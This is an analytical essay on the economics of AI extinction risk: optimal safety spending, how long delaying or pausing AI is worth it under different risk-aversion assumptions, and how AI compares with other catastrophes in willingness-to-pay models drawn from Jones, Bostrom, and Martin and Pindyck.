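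Returns also fall as spending grows. Shulman and Thornley give an example with two ways to prevent an engineered pandemic, each of which would halve a 1% risk if used alone. The first would lower the risk by 0.5 points, but adding the second would lower it by only another 0.25. The supply of researchers also limits useful spending. At $500,000 per researcher, 1% of U.S. GDP would employ 620,000 people, far more than could learn the subject quickly.

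Suppose, as an illustration, that every tenfold increase in spending lowers the extinction risk by 0.05 percentage points, so that the first billion dollars achieves as much as the next nine. Society should then spend about $50 billion a year for ten years, or about a sixth of 1% of GDP. If each tenfold increase achieves only a tenth as much, it should spend $5 billion a year. Both amounts are small compared with Jones's results, but under this formula some spending is always worthwhile. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls it "straightforward" to justify $100 billion a year, which is closer to these figures than to his 15.8% of GDP.

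Spending could also raise the risk. The same commenter notes that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of increasing it, and would be very concerned if a government spent $100 billion a year. Jones's formula leaves out this possibility because it assumes that more money always lowers the risk. If a program has a 60% chance of lowering the risk and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, its average effect is a fifth of the reduction its supporters hope for, and the break-even amounts in the table are five times as hard to reach.

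### One country paying for everyone's safety

Chevalier uses asteroids to test whether governments spend as much on preventing extinction as the VSL implies. The United States spent less than $2 billion on planetary defense from 2015 to 2024, including a 2022 mission that changed an asteroid's path. She assumes a total cost of $3 billion and guesses that the program halved the risk of a devastating impact. Over ten years, that lowers the risk to Americans by about 0.0012 percentage points and saves about 4,000 lives on average. The spending implies that a life is worth about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million implied by Jones's model.

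Her figure is probably somewhat too low, because she treats a strike by a city-destroying asteroid as if it would kill the whole U.S. population. Counting only asteroids large enough to threaten civilization raises the implied value to about $1.2 million. But the benefits could last much longer than ten years, which would lower the value. Either way, the government spent far less than the standard calculation would justify, although 60% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought asteroid defense should be NASA's highest priority.

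Chevalier suggests that people may consider extinction less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or may find it hard to think about tiny probabilities. She also points to free riding, since a country can benefit from protection that others pay for. Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defense as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing. She thinks free riding could be a worse problem with AI. If the United States held back its AI development, other countries might speed up theirs for the economic gains, which would undo some of the safety benefit.

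Free riding matters less if one country has enough at stake to act alone. The break-even table counts only American lives, so the United States would gain from a $10 billion program that met its target even if no other country contributed. Cooperation matters more for expensive projects. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion program that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The program would cost more than the $646 billion the United States would gain, but would be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

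Companies face the same problem. In Gilson's article, Jones calls the race among AI labs a prisoner's dilemma, because each lab does better by racing no matter what the others do. He suggests taxing the chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research.

### How much is the world spending?

Shulman and Thornley put spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year. They cite Ord's estimate of $10 million to $50 million for 2020, so their figure may be out of date. The United States alone spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019. A summary of *The Economics of p(doom)* describes current spending on AI risk as "close to zero dollars". In January 2026, Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Government support may be shrinking. Chevalier wrote in September 2025 that Congress and the president had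 kept planetary defense in the 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk.

Any total depends on what counts as safety work. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests makes it both safer and easier to sell, but may do little to prevent extinction. If a broader definition raised the total to $1 billion a year, that would still be about 1/300 of the 1% of GDP that Jones recommends, and 1/50 of the $50 billion in the illustration above. Even the more pessimistic version of that illustration implies that spending should be five times as high.

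## When is delaying AI worth the growth it costs?

With Jones's numbers, removing a one-time extinction risk of 1% is worth delaying AI by about 1.4 years under log utility, 5.7 years at γ = 2 and 12.7 years at γ = 3. If AI would also halve the death rate, the delay worth accepting at γ = 2 drops to 1.6 years. These delays are new calculations from his model of a one-time decision, because Jones doesn't calculate how long to wait.

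### What a year of delay costs

Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year until AI arrives and by 10% afterwards. If AI comes a year late, people are about 8% poorer in every later year than they would have been.

At γ = 2, welfare per person is 341.7 with AI and 325 without it, so AI adds 16.7. Each year of delay shrinks that gain by about 4%. Half of this comes from discounting. The other half comes from ordinary growth, because people will be 2% richer by then and extra consumption will do them less good. After a delay of T years the gain is 16.7 × e^(−0.04T). Removing a 1% risk saves 1% of 341.7, or 3.4. The longest delay worth accepting is the one that uses up exactly this amount:

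16.7 × (1 − e^(−0.04T)) = 3.4, so T = 5.7

The same steps work for other values of γ. If p is the risk that the delay removes and δ* is the risk cutoff for never adopting AI, then

T = −log(1 − p/δ*) / x

where x is the yearly rate at which the gain shrinks: 2% under log utility, 4% at γ = 2 and 6% at γ = 3. What matters is how large the risk is compared with the cutoff. Removing a risk above the cutoff is worth waiting forever.

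The next table turns the question round and gives the reduction in extinction risk, in percentage points, that would pay for a delay.

| Delay | Log utility | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | γ = 2 with longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 1 year | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| 2 years | 1.4 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 1.3 |
| 5 years | 3.5 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 3.1 |
| Forever | 36 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 29 |

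With longer lives, about 0.5 of the 0.64 points for a one-year delay come from deaths that AI would have prevented during that year. Higher risk aversion can reduce this part only slightly, so the total is still 0.58 points at γ = 3.

Delay would cost less than the table suggests if AI raised annual growth by only 1.8 percentage points, as the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected under rapid AI progress. A one-year delay would then break even if it reduced the risk by 0.23 percentage points under log utility, or by 0.09 points at γ = 2.

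The table also assumes that no risk remains after the delay. If some does, waiting also gives everyone another year of life before they face the danger. When 10% remains, the risk reduction needed to justify a one-year delay with longer lives falls from 0.64 to 0.45 points.

### How long to wait while safety improves

The figures in the table are based on a known reduction in risk from delay. Bostrom instead assumes a rate at which safety research lowers the risk and asks when to launch superintelligence. He assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which implies yearly death rates of 2.5% before the launch and 0.07% after a successful one. Waiting a year lowers the risk at launch, but each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, too soon to benefit.

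Setting the two effects equal gives a threshold. People should launch as soon as the extinction risk is below

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch, and s is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, s is 10.5% and the threshold is about 19%. People who face a 20% risk should then wait eight months, and people who face a 50% risk should wait a little over nine years.

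Both very fast and very slow progress in reducing the risk favor an early launch. If the risk falls by 90% a year, waiting 1.3 years is enough to deal with a 20% risk. If it falls by 1% a year, waiting reduces the risk so little that launching immediately is better, even at a risk of 50%.

Bostrom calculates that discounting future years at 3% lengthens the optimal wait at a 20% risk from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, people should launch immediately. If extra years of life have diminishing value as well, they should wait 1.1 years.

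The constant 2.5% death rate matters more than any of these changes, and it is too high for a short delay. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. The death rate of people now alive reaches 2.5% only once many of them have grown old. Using 0.8% instead lowers the risk threshold for an immediate launch from 19% to about 6% and lengthens the wait at a 20% risk to several years.

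The choice of whose welfare counts matters even more. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, as Bostrom summarizes it, weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against other threats to humanity that build up while people wait. A planner who cares only about whether humanity survives would weigh the launch risk against those threats instead of individual deaths. The table compares several planners under the same assumption, that the launch risk falls by 10% a year. Bostrom calculated only the waits for his own planner.

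| Planner | Launch at once if the risk is below | Wait from a 5% risk | Wait from a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, people now alive | 19% | None | 8 months |
| Bostrom, with 3% discounting | 15% | None | 2.6 years |
| Jones, log utility | 5.9% | None | 12 years |
| Jones, γ = 2 with longer lives | 5.2% | None | 13 years |
| Jones, γ = 2 | 1.6% | 14 years | 30 years |
| Humanity's survival only, other threats of 0.1% a year | 0.9% | 16 years | 29 years |

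All these planners agree about the danger and about how fast research reduces it. They disagree about who counts, what AI would do for health and how much extra consumption is worth. Because of these disagreements, at a starting risk of 20%, some would delay AI for months and others for decades.

### Developing quickly and pausing late

Safety research may work better once a dangerous system exists, because researchers can then test that system and use it to help with their work. Until then, they study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Bostrom therefore considers a pause that begins when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks, is ready but not yet widely deployed.

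In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months of the pause and 25% a year for the next 12 months, which removes almost half of it in 1.3 years. The rate then drops to 5% or 10% a year, and to 2% after five more years. If AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then, the best pause is 3.6 months when the risk today is 5%, about nine months when it is 20%, and 1.3 years when it is 50%.

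He also lets society speed up the years before AGI, and summarizes the resulting advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In the same scenario with a 20% risk, people should reach AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would.

These durations follow almost directly from the assumed rates. A pause of 3.6 months or 1.3 years is often best because Bostrom assumes that progress slows at those points. He gives reasons to expect a burst of progress once AGI exists, but no measurements. If the best research needed many years of work on weaker systems, hurrying through that period would lose much of its value.

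Bostrom adds safety tests in another version of his model. Nobody knows the true risk at the start, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with an 80% risk will therefore usually fail, but a single test barely distinguishes a 10% risk from a 20% one. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch by a little over a year and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it brings the launch forward by about two years, because good results make further waiting unnecessary. Tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to stop when a system fails.

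### Waiting to learn whether the technology is harmful

In Bostrom's model, waiting makes AI safer. Waiting can also be worthwhile when it only reveals whether AI is dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, in which case some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back. They give the example of schools, which might be unable to drop language models even after finding that they hurt learning.

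Let Q_O and Q_N be what a sector produces with the old and new technologies, which grow at rates g_O and g_N. Let b be the current belief that the technology will prove harmful, λ the yearly chance that the harm appears if so, and η the chance that the sector is then stuck. The yearly damage is d times Q_N. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should adopt it when

Q_N − Q_O > b × λ × η × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1) × Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

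The left side is this year's extra output. The right side is the chance that the sector gets trapped this year, multiplied by the value of everything it would lose from then on. As years pass without trouble, b falls and Q_N pulls ahead, so more sectors adopt, and the least dangerous should go first. Adoption should typically start slowly and accelerate only once society is fairly sure that nothing will go wrong.

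Their most surprising result is that faster growth in a new technology can justify adopting it later. Suppose the new technology starts out 20% better than the old one, the old one grows by 2% a year, and ρ is 5%. People believe there is a 20% chance that the new technology will prove harmful. If it is harmful, the harm has a 10% chance of appearing each year, and a sector using the technology then has a 50% chance of being stuck with damages of twice its output. Under the formula, adoption should wait 12 years if the new technology grows by 3% a year, 14 years at 4%, and about 17 years at 4.5%.

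Acemoglu and Lensman explain that damages grow along with the technology's abilities. They add that when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses little. The result depends on people valuing each extra unit of output equally, however rich they are. In Jones's model at γ = 2, a delay must remove slightly more risk to be worthwhile when growth is faster. A one-year delay has to remove 0.25 points of risk if AI growth is 30%, compared with 0.19 at 10%.

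Their model fits harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks or job losses better than extinction. Gradual adoption protects society because a disaster damages only the sectors that have already adopted AI. If a single AI system could kill everyone, keeping it out of most of the economy would give much less protection.

The model also assumes that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and also models the case without it. In that two-period model, harm can come to light in the first period only if people use AI, and more use makes discovery more likely.

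For example, suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if harmful, damage of 4, and the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. If people can't learn whether AI is harmful, they should use it only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If they can learn from use and then stop, they should adopt it fully in the first period if the chance of harm is below 39%. The draft's printed formula would give 61%, but it has a minus sign where the model's equations give a plus. If people can't stop, they should adopt AI fully only if the chance of harm is below 15%, and start with partial use if it is between 15% and about 28%.

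Whether researchers can learn anything by delaying AI depends on the danger. Wide use may be the only way to find out how AI affects schools or jobs. Useful evidence about extinction risk has to come from tests and smaller accidents, and researchers can gather some of it before a system is released.

### When growth itself buys safety

Slower growth can also be dangerous. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, a 2020 working paper that both Bostrom and Jones describe, Leopold Aschenbrenner assumes that extinction risk rises with total consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people in the model get richer, they value life more relative to consumption, so society gradually shifts research from new products to protection. The yearly extinction risk therefore rises at first and later falls. Aschenbrenner calls the dangerous middle period the "time of perils", when humanity is advanced enough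 to destroy itself but too poor to spend heavily on preventing it.

Faster growth makes each year of this period more dangerous but also makes the period shorter. Suppose society has to become five times richer before it will pay for full protection. At 2% growth that takes 80 years, and a yearly risk of 0.2% adds up to about 15%. At 4% growth it takes 40 years, so even a yearly risk of 0.3% would add up to only about 11%. In this simple case, doubling growth lowers the total risk as long as the yearly risk less than doubles.

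The argument is strongest for risks that people already live with, such as nuclear war, because a slowdown wouldn't remove them. It is weaker when the growth comes from the dangerous technology itself. The one-time risk in Jones's model arrives with AI, so hurrying improves safety only if the wealth that AI creates can pay for protection before the danger strikes. But AI could also shorten the time of perils for other threats, and a long delay would leave humanity exposed to them for longer. The last row of the planner table accounts for this longer exposure. Raising the other threats from 0.1% to 1% a year raises the AI risk at which that planner would launch from 0.9% to about 9%.

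### Pausing an AI that stays dangerous

A pause is worth less if AI carries a yearly risk that society can end by switching AI off. *An Extension for EAs* tests a six-month pause in a world where AI brings 30% growth and an extinction risk of 1% a year. Safety work during the pause lowers the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%.

The pause raised welfare only when γ was fairly low and either society discounted the future lightly or the risk fell by the larger amount. In the best case, it raised the discounted value of the future by 3.27%. In the delay table, by contrast, a higher γ makes waiting more attractive. A likely reason for the difference is that a society with a high γ runs AI for only a few years before stopping, so its total risk is already small and a pause can reduce it by less.

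The post then models a society that chooses how long to pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In one case the best choice is to wait 13 years, which lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.27%. In many other cases the original table shows no pause. But according to a correction from August 2025, the code behind that table had settled on local optima, and the repaired code finds some pauses where the table has none. The post is therefore poor evidence that a long pause is usually a mistake.

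### What a year or two would have to achieve

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing the most advanced AI to gain an extra year or two. In Jones's model, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers extinction risk by at least 1.4 percentage points under log utility, or 0.38 points at γ = 2. If AI would also lengthen lives, the threshold at γ = 2 rises to 1.3 points.

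If safety research cut the remaining risk by 10% a year, a two-year delay would lower a 10% risk by 1.9 percentage points, enough to justify the delay in all three cases. It would lower a 3% risk, roughly the Metaculus estimate, by only 0.57 points, which is enough only if γ = 2 and lives don't get longer. By Bostrom's original calculation, a two-year delay would have to lower a 10% risk by about 4.5 points, so 1.9 would not be enough.

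The 2023 open letter that Gans quotes asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Such a pause is worth it if it lowers the risk by at least 0.06 to 0.36 percentage points, depending on γ. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a global ban of unlimited length. They regard extinction as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence, and at that level of risk every version of Jones's model above supports a ban. If the risk is 10% and γ = 2, the model supports a permanent ban only if AI wouldn't lengthen lives.

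### Does delay lower the risk?

The break-even figures are small, but none of these models provides evidence that a delay would reach them, because each one assumes a rate of safety progress. The argument that a delay would help is that researchers need time to test systems, find failures and fix them, and they have little time when companies race each other.

Most arguments against delay concern what happens elsewhere during a pause. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. It could shift work to less careful developers or drive it underground, and an exemption for national security could push AI into military hands. Chips and algorithms could keep improving while training stops, so progress could jump suddenly after the pause, without giving people a chance to get used to weaker systems first. The jump would also let growth catch up faster, which would reduce the consumption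 lost to the pause, but it could make the end of the pause more dangerous.

Suppose a leading company's system carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. A one-year pause would cut this to 9%, but the company might lose its lead to a rival whose system carries a 15% risk. At γ = 2 with longer lives, the pause is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the lead is below about 9%.

Bostrom considers a pause by the leading company the least troublesome kind, because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. He thinks current leads are only a few months, which would roughly cover the 3.6 months in which he expects the fastest safety progress, but not a pause of a year or two. A longer pause would need competitors to agree or governments to compel them. He suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that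 the biggest data centers are idle.

Such agreements also risk making a temporary pause permanent. In Jones's model, even a 5% chance of this adds 1.7 percentage points to the risk reduction that a two-year pause must achieve under log utility, and 1.4 points if AI would lengthen lives, more than doubling the requirement in both cases. At γ = 2 without longer lives, it adds only 0.2 points, because society gains little from AI in that case and so would lose little by giving it up.

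## How does AI fit into a choice among several catastrophes?

Spending on AI safety competes with spending on other threats if the AI disaster would make people poorer, but not if it would kill everyone. Suppose society would give up at most 25% of its consumption to remove an AI risk while seven other threats remain, and that γ = 2. If society also averts the worst of those seven, the most it should pay to remove the AI risk falls to about 17% if AI threatens only consumption, but rises to about 31% if AI threatens extinction.

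Martin and Pindyck used the seven threats to illustrate their rule. Their appendix also names four that they ignored (nuclear war, gamma-ray bursts, asteroid impacts and nanotechnology), but not AI. The later *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* (Noy and Uher, 2022) covers misaligned AI, solar flares, supervolcanoes and pandemics. A 2022 law required the U.S. government to assess global catastrophic risks, and the resulting RAND report (2024) covers AI, asteroids, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

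No published work appears to apply the rule to AI. Three of the papers that cite Martin and Pindyck deal with AI: Noy and Uher's survey, Jones's paper on safety spending and *The Paradox of Doom*. None seems to address which of several catastrophes society should avert. The calculations below are new, and the 25% is an assumption.

### Adding AI to the seven threats

As before, R combines time preference and growth, and L is the yearly harm from catastrophes. For the seven threats at γ = 2, R − L is 0.0264. If willingness to pay (WTP) to avert the AI disaster is 25%, the benefit B of averting it is 1/0.75 − 1, or 1/3. This corresponds to a yearly harm of 0.0066, the same as the harm from a 0.66% yearly chance of permanently halving everyone's consumption.

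Adding the harm from AI lowers R − L from 0.0264 to 0.0198. The benefit B of averting a threat is that threat's harm divided by R − L, so every other B is multiplied by 1 + B(AI), an increase of one third. The WTP to avert the mega-virus, for example, rises from 15.9% to 20.1%.

If society averts the AI disaster, its score under the rule that benefits add and costs multiply is

(4/3) × (1 + ΣB) / [(1 + K(AI)) × Π(1 + K)]

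where the B's are the original ones. AI only multiplies the score by a constant, so the best choice among the other seven doesn't change. Society should still avert the mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms. Their combined score was 1.285, so the total is 1.713/(1 + K(AI)).

If society leaves the AI risk in place, the score is (1 + (4/3)ΣB)/Π(1 + K). The larger benefits now narrowly justify averting a climate catastrophe too, because society's WTP to avert it after averting the other five threats is 4.03% and the cost is 4%. The best score is 1.418.

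Averting the AI disaster is worthwhile if 1.713/(1 + K(AI)) is above 1.418, so K(AI) must be below 0.208, which means a cost below 17.2% of consumption. This limit is lower than 25% because the other projects make the future safer, so a loss from AI does less harm. The cost of those projects hardly matters, since society pays nearly the same amount for them whether or not it averts the AI disaster.

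The next table repeats the calculation for other values of the WTP.

| WTP to avert the AI disaster while the other seven threats remain | Threats to avert if society leaves the AI risk in place | Most that society should pay to avert the AI disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | The original five | 7% |
| 25% | The original five and climate | 17% |
| 50% | All seven | 34% |
| 70% | All seven | 47% |

Risk aversion matters much more than these numbers suggest. Under log utility the limit stays at 25%, because other catastrophes have no effect on WTP. At γ = 4 the limit falls from 25% to 4%. With γ that high, the seven threats are so harmful that removing almost any risk is worth a lot while they remain. It is worth much less after society has averted the worst of them.

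### When the disaster is extinction

Extinction reverses this result. If the extinction risk occurs once, at the start, and we value survival as Jones does, utility has a ceiling of 7 at γ = 2. With ρ at 2%, total welfare per person would be 7/0.02 = 350 if utility stayed at that ceiling. While all seven threats remain, welfare falls short of this by 1/0.0264 = 37.8, leaving 312.2. Society would pay 25% of consumption to remove an extinction risk of 4.0%, because the payment raises the shortfall by 12.6, which is 4.0% of 312.2.

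Averting the best set of five other threats lowers the shortfall to 29.4, including the cost of averting them, and raises welfare to 320.6. The same extinction risk now lowers welfare by 12.9. Society would give up as much as 31% of consumption to remove that risk, which would raise the shortfall to 42.4.

| What the AI disaster would do | γ | WTP while the other threats remain | Most society should pay once it averts the best set of other threats |
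|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce consumption | 2 | 25% | 17% |
| Reduce consumption | 4 | 25% | 4% |
| Kill everyone | 2 | 25% | 31% |
| Kill everyone | 4 | 25% | 45% |

Protection against pandemics and terrorism makes survival more valuable and each unit of consumption easier to give up. An estimate of willingness to pay to prevent extinction would therefore be too low if it left out that protection. Martin and Pindyck derived their hurdle rate for losses of consumption, so it is not a reason against paying to prevent extinction.

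The effect of an extinction risk that society can't remove on the other projects also depends on its timing. If the whole risk falls at the start, survivors face the same choice among the seven threats. A yearly risk acts like a higher time preference rate, because people are less likely to be alive to enjoy later benefits. With a 1% yearly risk, the WTP to avert the mega-virus falls from 15.9% to 12.1%, and bioterrorism drops out of the best set of threats to avert.

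This is a simple case of a finding by Growiec and Prettner. As *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* summarizes it, people become more impatient and invest less in risk-reducing projects as existential risk rises.

### AI as a bonanza and a catastrophe

Martin and Pindyck also apply their rule to what they call bonanzas: projects, such as basic research, that make good surprises more likely. In their model a bonanza arrives at random and permanently multiplies consumption by some factor z above 1. If it arrives at a yearly rate λ, it raises R − L by

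G = λ × (1 − E[z^(1−γ)])

The benefits of bonanzas add and their costs multiply, as they do for catastrophes. But when γ is above 1, G can never exceed λ, however large the bonanza. At γ = 2, a doubling of consumption gives a G of 0.5λ, a tenfold rise gives 0.9λ, and an infinite rise gives λ. The harm from a catastrophe has no such limit, since a loss of 90% counts as 9λ and a loss of 99% as 99λ.

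Adopting AI would mean accepting both the good and the bad surprises. Their method merges two kinds of event when one policy affects both, so the net effect of AI is G minus L. If AI costs nothing to adopt, society should adopt it when G is larger than L, whatever other threats it faces. If the good surprise is a doubling and the bad one a halving, this requires doublings to be more than 2^(γ−1) times as frequent as halvings. That threshold is two at γ = 2, four at γ = 3 and eight at γ = 4.

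Suppose AI has a 4% chance each year of doubling consumption, in addition to the 0.66% chance of halving it. Doublings are then about six times as likely as halvings, so society should adopt AI at γ = 2 or 3 and reject it at γ = 4. The table gives the scores at γ = 2, assuming society also makes the best choice among the other seven threats.

| Decision about AI | Other threats to avert | Score |
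|---|---|---|
| Reject AI | The original five | 1.28 |
| Adopt AI and accept the risk | The original five except bioterrorism | 1.74 |
| Adopt AI and remove the risk at no cost | The original five except bioterrorism | 1.97 |

Adopting risky AI is as good as rejecting it and having 36% more consumption forever. Society should pay up to about 12% of consumption to remove the risk while keeping the benefits. This is less than the earlier 17% limit because the expected doublings make the future richer, so losses there matter less.

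Steady growth has the same effect. If AI raised growth from 2% to 10% a year, the mega-virus would be the only one of the seven threats still worth averting at γ = 2, and WTP to avert the AI disaster would fall from 25% to about 6%. That result probably understates the case for prevention, because Martin and Pindyck assume that costs rise in proportion to consumption. Inspecting shipping containers, for example, shouldn't still take 3% of consumption in an economy 50 times richer.

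Again, extinction is different, because faster growth raises the share of consumption that society would give up to prevent it.

### AI that changes other risks

AI could cause a catastrophe directly or make other catastrophes more likely. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, describes how AI could lead to more destructive warfare or military escalation, advance bioscience faster than governments can manage, or escape human control. ALLFED, an organization that studies how to feed people after global disasters, adds that AI might make it easier to engineer bioweapons and attack critical infrastructure.

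Martin and Pindyck's method of merging related catastrophes applies to these links if each effect of AI is a change in how often some catastrophe occurs. Suppose that, besides posing the risk of the AI disaster with a WTP of 25%, AI doubles the number of bioterrorist attacks. Society would then pay 30% of consumption to avoid both effects. The increase is small because Martin and Pindyck assume that an attack costs 3% of GDP and kills few people. If AI instead doubled the number of pandemics as bad as the mega-virus, by making it possible to engineer such pathogens, the WTP would be 44%.

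AI could also prevent pandemics by speeding up vaccine development. If it halved the number of mega-virus outbreaks, the WTP to eliminate AI would fall from 25% to 16%. Even if it prevented all of them, the WTP would be 6%. But the WTP for a safety program that removed the AI disaster and kept the vaccines would be 23%. Policies that target the danger but keep the medical benefits therefore justify a higher cost than a general halt.

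*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a standard of evidence that these figures can't meet. The paper points out that cyberattacks, economic shocks and military errors all happen without advanced AI, so researchers need to show how AI changes their likelihood, scale or speed in a specific setting. To claim that AI threatens human existence, they must also explain why people couldn't recover. Nobody has good estimates of how much AI raises or lowers the frequency of pandemics, so a doubling and a halving are both guesses.

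### Disasters that strike together

The model assumes that catastrophes arrive independently, so merging their arrival rates doesn't account for one disaster triggering another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes how damaged infrastructure can cut off communication, which makes it harder to coordinate a response, while economic losses leave less money for repairs.

Suppose two disasters each halve consumption and each strike at a yearly rate λ. With risk aversion γ = 2, their combined harm is 2λ if they are independent. If they always strike together, consumption falls to a quarter and the harm is 3λ, even though the number of halvings is the same. At γ = 4, the harm is 14λ if they are independent and 63λ if they strike together, while under log utility it is the same in both cases. Ignoring the links between AI and other threats therefore leads to a much larger error when risk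 aversion is higher.

The benefits of prevention also no longer add. At γ = 2, averting either of the linked disasters lowers the harm from 3λ to λ, so each project alone provides two-thirds of the benefit of doing both. Society should still compare combinations of projects, but that requires knowing how often the disasters coincide, which past data can't show for AI.

The model also assumes that catastrophes can recur. With no other threats, the WTP to avert a disaster that halves consumption, again with a 0.66% yearly chance, would be 16.5% if it could recur and 12.4% if it could happen only once. Extinction can't recur, so the extinction table uses a one-time risk and a separate value for survival.

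### Which kind of cost fits AI safety?

If safety slows growth instead of taking a share of consumption, the ordinary cost-benefit test applies to disasters that reduce consumption, as Martin and Pindyck concede. At γ = 2, society should then accept up to 0.66 percentage points less growth each year to avert the AI disaster that would reduce consumption, whether or not it also averts the other threats.

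Safety measures for AI have both kinds of cost. Research, testing and computer security use workers and equipment, so they cost a share of consumption. A permanent limit on how fast companies may develop AI costs growth. A delay makes people poorer by a fixed proportion in later years without changing the long-run growth rate, so its cost is closer to a share of consumption than to a loss of growth. The hurdle rate therefore applies to a delay that reduces the risk of a consumption disaster, but not to a permanent limit.

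The hurdle rate makes little practical difference for research budgets. Spending 1% of GDP on safety for ten years reduces welfare about as much as a permanent 0.3% consumption tax. With γ = 2 and the other five threats also averted, this spending is worthwhile if it permanently removes about 1.3% of the AI risk. The interaction between projects would matter more for measures that permanently cost several percent of consumption.

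If AI could cause extinction, society can't judge a policy to prevent it without knowing which other dangers will be removed, even when the policy's cost is stated as lost growth. At γ = 2, society would give up 0.66 percentage points of growth to remove the 4.0% extinction risk while the other seven threats remain, and 1.17 points after averting five of them. The amount rises because survival is worth more when the future is better.
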